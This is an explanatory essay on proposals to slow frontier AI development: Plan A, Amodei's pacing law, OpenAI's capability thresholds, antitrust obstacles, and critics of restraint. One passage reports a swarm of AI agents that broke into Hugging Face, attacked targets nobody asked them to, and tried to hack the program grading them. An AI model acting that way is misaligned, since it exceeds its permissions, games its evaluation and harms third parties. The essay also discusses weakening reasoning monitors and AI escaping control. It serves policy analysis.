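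In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson quantifies the opposite worry, that AI could improve much faster if the deal collapsed after years of growth in computing power. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The paper estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway recursive self-improvement about five times faster, so a 100-fold increase makes it about 25 times faster and a 10,000-fold increase about 625 times faster. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and about 14 hours after a collapse in 2040.

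Plan A relies on the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres, and Davidson doubted that a government would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, a state that destroys a cheater's data centres must expect to lose its own, so the same fear discourages it from enforcing the deal. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the data centres, and by then those factories and robots would make up most of the economy. Davidson suggested letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but governments that made the deal because they didn't trust AI would probably find that hard to accept.

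Davidson leaned towards starting the other way round, by capping hardware and letting capability grow slowly through better software. Governments could later allow more chips if they needed them, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. The disadvantages are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that the resulting models may be harder to understand. Davidson was unsure which version is safer and remained sympathetic to Plan A overall. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* shared some of his concern, arguing that a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments manage badly, can use up political will and the leader's advantage while computing power accumulates. It still judged even a naive slowdown probably better than none.

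In remarks reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, predicted that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thought that attempting Plan A, with its controlled pace of development, might also produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut development down.

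### Who would set the ceiling

Two rivals that raise a ceiling together must repeatedly agree on what is safe. In Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators approve, American ones object, and the two presidents shout and bargain until both countries ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objected that this is hardly a procedure. States normally sign agreements to reduce what they have to fight over, and few would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would be settled. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even case-by-case bargaining with full information would improve on the present. That may be true, but the critic's point was that governments might refuse to join.

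A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement described a less dramatic failure. In this scenario, an Indian company releases a model that feels slightly smarter, and its published account of the method is too vague for others to check. The American regulator has 200 staff, many other complaints to handle and a busy president. By the time it acts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and trusted governments more to control physical objects such as chips and factories. This is a serious problem for a controlled pace, because regulators must keep judging which improvements to allow. MIRI's halt also restricts research, but its limits on training and chips don't require officials to decide how capable each new model is.

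Other critics feared the surveillance, because Plan A lets inspectors read most of what passes through the world's AI systems, and by the 2030s people would use those systems for nearly everything. Kokotajlo answered that the alternatives, apart from a shutdown, would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would see less of what they did. He added that Plan A would still work with much more private use. One of these critics thought governments would drop the privacy rules once they had the access. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answered people who had called the chip rules Orwellian, and explained that those rules exist so that neither country has to trust the other. But the critic objected mainly to inspectors reading what people ask AI to do, which is much more intrusive than knowing where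 the chips are.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned whether AI companies would remain private under such a deal. The reader argued that a government would have no reason to make a deal with China unless it believed superintelligence was near and as dangerous as Plan A assumes, and that a government that believed this would probably take over the companies.

### Why a trailing state might accept a tie

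Plan A responds to the objection that China would never agree to a deal. It argues that Chinese leaders have the same reasons as American leaders to fear losing control of AI, and in its scenario they also expect to lose the race. A tie that both sides enforce is therefore better for them than the result they expect without a deal.

A simple model supports this and also shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that each state values winning at 1, a tie at 0.5 and losing at 0, and that without a catastrophe the United States would win 70% of the time. China would win only 30% of the time, so it prefers the tie even if the race is perfectly safe. The United States needs another reason. Let d be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and let c be how much worse than losing a catastrophe would be. If the deal removes the danger completely, the United States prefers it when

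0.7(1 − d) − cd < 0.5, or d > 0.2 / (0.7 + c).

An American government that thinks catastrophe is no worse than losing (c = 0) will accept the tie only if the risk of catastrophe from racing is above 29%. If it thinks the step from losing to catastrophe is as bad as the step from winning to losing (c = 1), a risk of 12% is enough. Scher and colleagues argued that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade world leaders, which is nearly right if c = 1. But some danger would remain under any deal, and Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carried out Plan A. With that figure and c = 1, the United States should accept only if it puts the risk from racing above 25%, so a president who puts it at 10% would refuse. Kokotajlo's own estimate is above 25%, since he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

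The country that is ahead may be harder to persuade. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Forethought adds that if the deal later collapsed, China would resume the race from a much stronger position than it has today.

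China may also not think it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* put the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and listed many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots. A confident, rising power might not accept such intrusive inspections to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect. Kokotajlo agreed that this would weaken his argument about China, but said that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because whoever is falling behind usually does. The model supports his reply, since two sides that each have a 50% chance of winning both prefer the tie as soon as it is safer than the race. But the reply fails if the two governments disagree about who is ahead and each expects to win, because neither then thinks it needs a tie.

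History gives supporters of a deal only limited help. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* quotes a counterpart in Beijing who, when the writer mentioned American and Soviet coordination on nuclear weapons, answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This single anonymous remark suggests that a Chinese official might see an offer of a tie as a trap. Kokotajlo preferred to compare Plan A with the wartime alliance between the same two powers. Their staffs planned together constantly, although the countries had been close to enemies beforehand and the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. He also noted that nuclear weapons rarely threaten the state that owns them, whereas AI could turn on its owner, so the leading state has more reason to hold back. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking,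 while the danger from AI is a forecast that many people reject.

### Having a plan before the crisis

Supporters don't claim that governments would sign either agreement today, and Plan A treats its own adoption as unlikely. They expect opinion to change when AI causes a crisis. In Plan A, the 2028 American presidential election is mostly about AI, and the next president acts in 2029. Alexander cited the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Scher and colleagues likewise want measures ready for when world leaders decide to act.

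If a crisis persuaded the United States to stop alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues. Plan A's monitoring equipment would take an estimated one to two years to develop, so a government that began work on it only after the crisis would probably lose its lead before it could check that China was keeping a deal. Engineers can develop the equipment now, without anyone's agreement, and Kokotajlo urged them to.

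Having a plan ready does not create the crisis or determine what people conclude from it. A frightened government might take over its AI companies, as the reader of the announcement expected, or decide to race harder. Some people expect no crisis. The journalist Timothy B. Lee called the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to start, because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz disagreed about the danger with people who don't expect superintelligence soon, but he thought they were right to oppose Plan A, since they would be giving up a lot to prevent something they don't believe will happen.

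Mowshowitz told people who accept the danger but think the politics hopeless that they should get to work on an alternative. That doesn't make either government more likely to agree. Greenblatt had a better answer to the complaint that too many things must go right. He thought verification and openness would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest of Plan A poorly, and that a weak version could grow into a stronger one. *Additional research for Plan A* also invited work on plans that are less desirable but easier for governments to put into practice.

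Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He believes Chinese developers depend so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If so, the United States could pause alone for longer than six months. As one early step, he favours requiring AI companies to use, say, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

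## The case for leading developers slowing down together under law

Many people at the leading AI companies also want regulation to begin with American developers. They want those developers to slow down together, under rules that bind all of them, while the United States is still ahead of China. This approach, called pacing, lets development continue, unlike MIRI's treaty.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Amodei, his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's Pachocki. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open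 Letter*, a day later the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

The signers warned that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. They also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. So people inside the companies accept a central premise of the argument against safety methods that reduce competitiveness, which is that a developer who slows down alone loses ground. But they asked only for the means to slow down, and asking required no sacrifice from their employers. The letter is therefore better evidence of the signers' worry than of their companies' willingness to accept a high safety tax.

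### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

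Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent, so researchers could not have learned much from them about preventing such behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from today's models. If developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

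Greenblatt's Plan B provides about a year or two of extra time. MIRI thinks a halt may have to last decades, so pacing makes most sense to people who expect alignment to be only moderately hard.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, a permanent place inside the company. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
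2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is a unilateral strategy, and the other two are negotiated. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislators worked, because passing laws takes time. Two rivals responded the same day. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

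### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei supplied some of those details in a second essay, which outlines a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them:

1. Developers must assess a model's risks before they release it, and also when they train it or use it inside the company.
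2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
4. After finishing a powerful new model, a developer must wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.
5. If a model's capabilities pass set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, the government can stop the developer from training or deploying it.

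The fourth element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It would require a wait while people test the new model and improve its safeguards, and regulators could extend that wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control. Amodei conceded that AI systems can't yet build their successors without people, but thought they might soon. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had found earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

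A simple model shows how the control rod works. Suppose a developer needs b days to build each new model, must then wait w days, and only afterwards puts that model to work on the next one. The number of generations in a year is

365 / (b + w).

| Days to build a model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 26.1 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

With invented building times of 120 and 14 days, the wait makes a moderate difference while building is slow and an enormous one when building is fast. However quickly AI learns to do the research, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year. The model exaggerates the delay, though, because the developer's older models can go on doing research while the newest one waits. It also puts no limit on how much each generation improves on the last, which is why Amodei needs the fifth element as well. (Anthropic's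 own trial of the idea uses a wait of 14 days.)

Amodei wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had followed the new rules.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to influence rivals long before any such law. Amodei (2026) calls this the race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds shows that responsible practices are possible, and it uses market pressure to make others adopt them. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He reports seeing something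 similar with customers and the media. Other companies can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

Amodei admitted that there is "a real tension here", because a company has more influence when it leads but also speeds up the whole field. He added that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind. He said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record justified the strategy on the whole.

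Mowshowitz accepted part of this. He liked the recruitment story but thought that candidates eager to fit in might praise a practice they don't much care about, which would mislead the other company about its importance. His bigger objection was that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade. A company has less reason to be first if it can also influence others from second place.

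Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so its record can't settle the dispute. But competition for recruits is unlikely to spread every safety practice equally well. A rival that loses a few good candidates may start publishing risk reports, which is fairly easy to do. It has much less reason to hold back its best model for three months while others release theirs. The race to the top can spread precautions with a low safety tax, but it does little to spread those with a high one. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

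### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, in the statement by Altman and Brockman about keeping people in control. They set out two principles. The first is that limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people should rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

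The first principle rests on a different worry from Amodei's. OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. Better alignment would therefore not be enough to justify unlimited capability. NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and said society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

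Any threshold needs a measure of capability that rivals will accept. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and, before each piece, assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces that actually came, its perplexity is

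(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, a model that gave the next three pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, because the product is 1/64 and the cube root of 64 is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1. So a capability threshold would be a perplexity that developers may not go below until they have shown that their safeguards work.

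Altman and Brockman called perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ, and OpenAI decided to publish its own progress although the figures are commercially sensitive. Perplexity is attractive because outsiders could run the same test on every company's models, though they would have to use the same text, keep it out of everyone's training data, and allow for differences in how companies divide text into pieces. A more serious problem is that a system can become more useful, and more dangerous, without predicting text any better, for instance if its developer gives it better tools or more time to think. Companies that agreed on perplexity alone could therefore keep competing in ways it doesn't measure.

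For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman wanted developers to show that they can monitor their models. Researchers can often read the reasoning a model writes out while it solves a problem, but according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman warned that this may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that the proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

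### Who sets the limit and who enforces it

The two companies' leaders agree that capability should not outrun safeguards, but they differ on who would decide.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | What happens about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Undecided | Undecided | An international effort to develop the tools |
| Amodei's essays | Legislators, with regulators able to extend the wait | Government agencies, with licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Export controls now, narrow agreements first, broader ones later |
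| OpenAI's November statement | Developers agree on standards, and society decides how far AI may exceed people | Undecided | Undecided |

OpenAI had been more specific about government in June, when it argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, rather than any single company or interest group, should determine the pace of AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed writing several state AI laws into federal law, barring states from making their own, and strengthening the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

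Amodei would leave the states free to go further than federal law in most areas. If Congress passes a weak law, a state could still require a longer wait under Amodei's scheme, while under OpenAI's only the federal rules would apply. A single national standard is easier for companies to follow, but Mowshowitz, who sided with Amodei on this, would let federal law override state rules for frontier AI only on the specific points it already covers.

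American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei proposes slowing them in other ways while American companies take more care. He wants the United States to stop shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protect models from theft, and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.

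The arithmetic shows why he ties these measures to pacing. If American developers have a three-month lead and slow down by 30%, as in the earlier example, a rival moving at full speed catches up in ten months. If export controls slow the rival by 20%, the gap closes by only a tenth of a month each month, and catching up takes 30 months. The figures are invented, but they show how slowing both sides can give the leader much more time to be careful.

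Amodei thought that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could give the United States and China more room to negotiate limits. They might begin by banning AI help with biological weapons and requiring tests before release, then agree to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Perhaps the least certain part of his plan is that China would negotiate because it had fallen further behind. The state newspaper China Daily compared his proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Beijing may also see such terms as containment, as Friedman warned it might see Plan A.

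### The objection that pacing is too weak

Some AI safety experts think Amodei's proposed law would let developers do most of what he fears. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, said the plan's waits are too short and that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

The table of waiting times partly supports Yoon. A developer that builds a model in 120 days with no wait produces three generations a year. If AI cuts the building time to 14 days, the developer could produce 26 generations a year with no wait, or three and a half with a 90-day wait. Each generation might be a bigger improvement than the last, so the 90-day wait would not by itself keep progress at its present speed. Regulators would have to lengthen the wait or use the fifth element to stop developers at a threshold.

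The case for a legally required slowdown depends on whether regulators can recognise a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that they can't, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. They feared that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz also worried about enforcement. He supported compulsory risk assessments but did not see how a law could stop an unwilling company from writing a report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. He noted that the big developers already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test adds little unless somebody can act on the results. The power to block models that Amodei proposed is meant to make that possible, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the tests.

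Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law and policy organisation, liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the company had so far supported only one federal bill, an October draft from the industry. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has promised to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested a fair test, which is to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

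Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal regulations. Common Dreams reported that Sanders compared AI development to speeding towards a cliff, where a driver has to brake, not just slow down a little.

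The bill and Amodei's law would both let the government stop dangerous development. The bill would halt advanced development until regulations exist, while Amodei's law would let it continue until a regulator finds a reason to stop it. If Westover and Sheffield are right that regulators can't tell which models are dangerous, regulators will seldom find that reason in time, and the bill would be much safer.

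Amodei replied that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, did not want to give up AI's benefits, and believed developers could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not. He also thought a full global pause was unlikely because governments would find it extremely difficult to verify.

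The point about authoritarian states counts against an American pause without China, which Scher and colleagues estimate would use up the American lead in about six months. Mowshowitz thought that lead was more comfortable than Amodei does, and noted that a company that catches up may not push the frontier much further. The point does not apply to a pause that includes China, and Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to state plainly whether he would favour one. If he wouldn't, his reasons must be the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be made safe. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or why Anthropic would notice in time if it stopped being true.

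### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law is also an obstacle to pacing, though not to safety methods that one company adopts alone. It prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, regardless of their justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

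If rival developers agree to release their next models six months later, their customers spend six months with worse products than competition would have given them. To an antitrust lawyer, this looks like an agreement to restrict output, and a safety motive may not excuse it. An engineers' society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978.

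In September, Amodei asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver before holding such conversations.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in Northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay. They also cite the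 employees' letter as a sign that coordination began in July.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could escape human control and "kill us all" if powerful companies decide on safety among themselves. The companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September, and no ruling or settlement seems to have been reported by early December.

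On the public evidence, the claim looks difficult to prove. Hassabis praised a direction and left the details open, and the only specific thing Altman promised to match was embedded evaluators, which don't restrict what a company sells. The plaintiffs would need to show that the companies committed to one another to do something that slows their products. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company that expects a lawsuit whenever its leader agrees with a rival has good reason to keep quiet.

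### Which kinds of cooperation look safe

Current and former antitrust officials mostly think the companies don't need an exemption, according to an analysis by lawyers on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use safety rules to keep out new competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.

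Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products. In his view, legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and offered a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

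Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC explained that companies could share technical information about cybersecurity threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, without much antitrust risk. The statement did not cover information about prices, output, customers, costs or business plans. It is a good model for developers who want to warn one another about a weakness in their systems, but it suits pacing poorly because the speed at which a company improves its products is a sensitive part of its business plans.

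According to the Mondaq analysis, developers run fairly little legal risk when they exchange information about vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defences, or test models together. The risk is greater when they discuss capabilities, release dates, spending on training, conditions for deployment or the pace of innovation. Even technical standards can create legal risk if they affect what companies can sell. A company that wants to cooperate should define the project narrowly, exchange as little sensitive information as possible and keep making its own decisions.

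This explains much of the apparent disagreement between Altman and Amodei. Each company can admit embedded evaluators on its own, and OpenAI can publish its perplexity figures without a promise from anyone else, so Altman was probably right that some of the work needn't wait. The same isn't true of Amodei's limits on the rate of progress, or of OpenAI's own capability thresholds if developers agree among themselves not to cross them. Kanter's remark that companies can make safe products without coordinating misses the difficulty, because fear of being overtaken by rivals stops them from slowing down alone.

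### What a statute would change

The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance. One proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is for the two agencies to announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Companies can also use a procedure called business review to ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan. Either would reassure developers, but only about what the agencies themselves will do. Courts may find the agencies' views persuasive but do not have to follow them, and state governments and private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, could still sue.

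Only Congress can create a new exemption. An exemption would protect companies in court as well as from the agencies, and Congress could write it to make an agreement on the pace of development lawful. But the agreement would still bind only the companies that joined, and Amodei fears that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

A law that sets the pace directly avoids both problems. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, each company would be obeying the law, and none would need a rival's promise. The subscribers who sued say they do not object to asking for such rules. Ferguson's worry about moats would remain, because large companies can afford testing and licensing more easily than new ones, but Congress could reduce it by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

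## The case against negotiated restraint

Some critics would oppose an agreement to slow down even if every government and company were ready to sign it. They expect it to help the least scrupulous rival, shield the largest companies from competition, give too much power to whoever enforces it, or delay cures and economic growth. How serious these dangers are depends on the plan, and plans range from a law that makes a few American companies wait 90 days to a treaty that halts training for decades.

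### Helping the less scrupulous rival

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published in Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argued that global AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They said that states break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that cheating is harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons, which need scarce and bulky components. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which McBride and Thierer thought governments and companies were very unlikely to grant. They therefore expected an agreement to constrain the United States while other countries caught up or overtook it. They also feared that authoritarian governments would use the talks to weaken international norms, as they said Russia and China had done with internet norms. They favoured dialogue about safety but opposed binding limits.

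American officials have given similar reasons. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, said in August 2026 that drug and aircraft regulators take years to approve new products. He predicted that "China's gonna win" if the United States treated AI the same way, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

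The law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that it makes sense only if a lead gained by dropping safeguards lasts, safeguards slow developers down considerably, and arriving first makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions.

Abiri's best evidence is how quickly leads in AI shrink. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It fell even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Followers can learn from published research, open models and people who change jobs, and better methods let them repeat a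 result for much less money. Abiri concluded that countries that drop safeguards accept permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

The figures are nearly two years old, and a small gap in users' votes can hide a larger one in the ability to do difficult research. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), even in November 2026 Amodei said American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether such a lead matters depends on what a developer can do with it. Abiri admitted that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, and people who expect rapid recursive self-improvement think it could.

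He is less convincing on whether safeguards slow developers down. He points out that the median time American regulators take to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, but ten months would still use up most or all of the lead Amodei describes. Greater efficiency also wouldn't shorten Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait, because the wait is meant to cause a delay.

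Chinese developers are regulated too. According to Abiri, regulators delayed the release of Baidu's ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months while they assessed its security. But Beijing dropped a plan to license every such service in advance, and its rules still give considerable weight to political content, so they are poor evidence that China would accept limits on capability.

Another reply is Kokotajlo's, that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less worth stealing, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out. Suppose that a fraction s of a rival's progress depends on the leader's. When the leader slows by a fraction t, the rival slows by st, so a lead of L months lasts for

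L / (t(1 − s)).

In the earlier example, a developer with a three-month lead slowed down by 30% and stayed ahead for ten months. If half the rival's progress depends on the leader's, the leader stays ahead for 20 months. One half is a guess, and the fraction would shrink as Chinese companies made more discoveries of their own.

McBride and Thierer's objection is strongest against a country that slows down alone or signs a treaty nobody can check. Some supporters of a global pause agree with that much. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander opposes calls for careful companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do, but supports working for a pause that covers everyone. Mowshowitz thinks people who are building something that might kill everyone should usually just stop.

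If the rival keeps its word, the objection is much weaker. A shared limit would still reduce the leader's advantage, but a lead is worth little if superintelligence escapes its builders' control. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that such systems would pursue their own objectives rather than serve as anyone's tools, in which case the country that built them first would gain nothing.

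### Protecting the largest companies

Sacks also accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's response to Amodei's proposed law: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said this was especially true of a company that sells a single family of models, and that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

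A company with revenue R that must pay F to assess each of its n models spends a share nF/R of its revenue on compliance. In a hypothetical case where each assessment costs $2 million, a company with five models and $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue, while one with ten custom models and $40 million in revenue spends 50%. This difference illustrates why Sacks cares about the number of models as well as the size of the company.

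Regulation has favored large incumbents before. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, recalls that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Even Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking law aimed at Wall Street, fell hardest on small banks. About 90% of them reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but shares the worry, and doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

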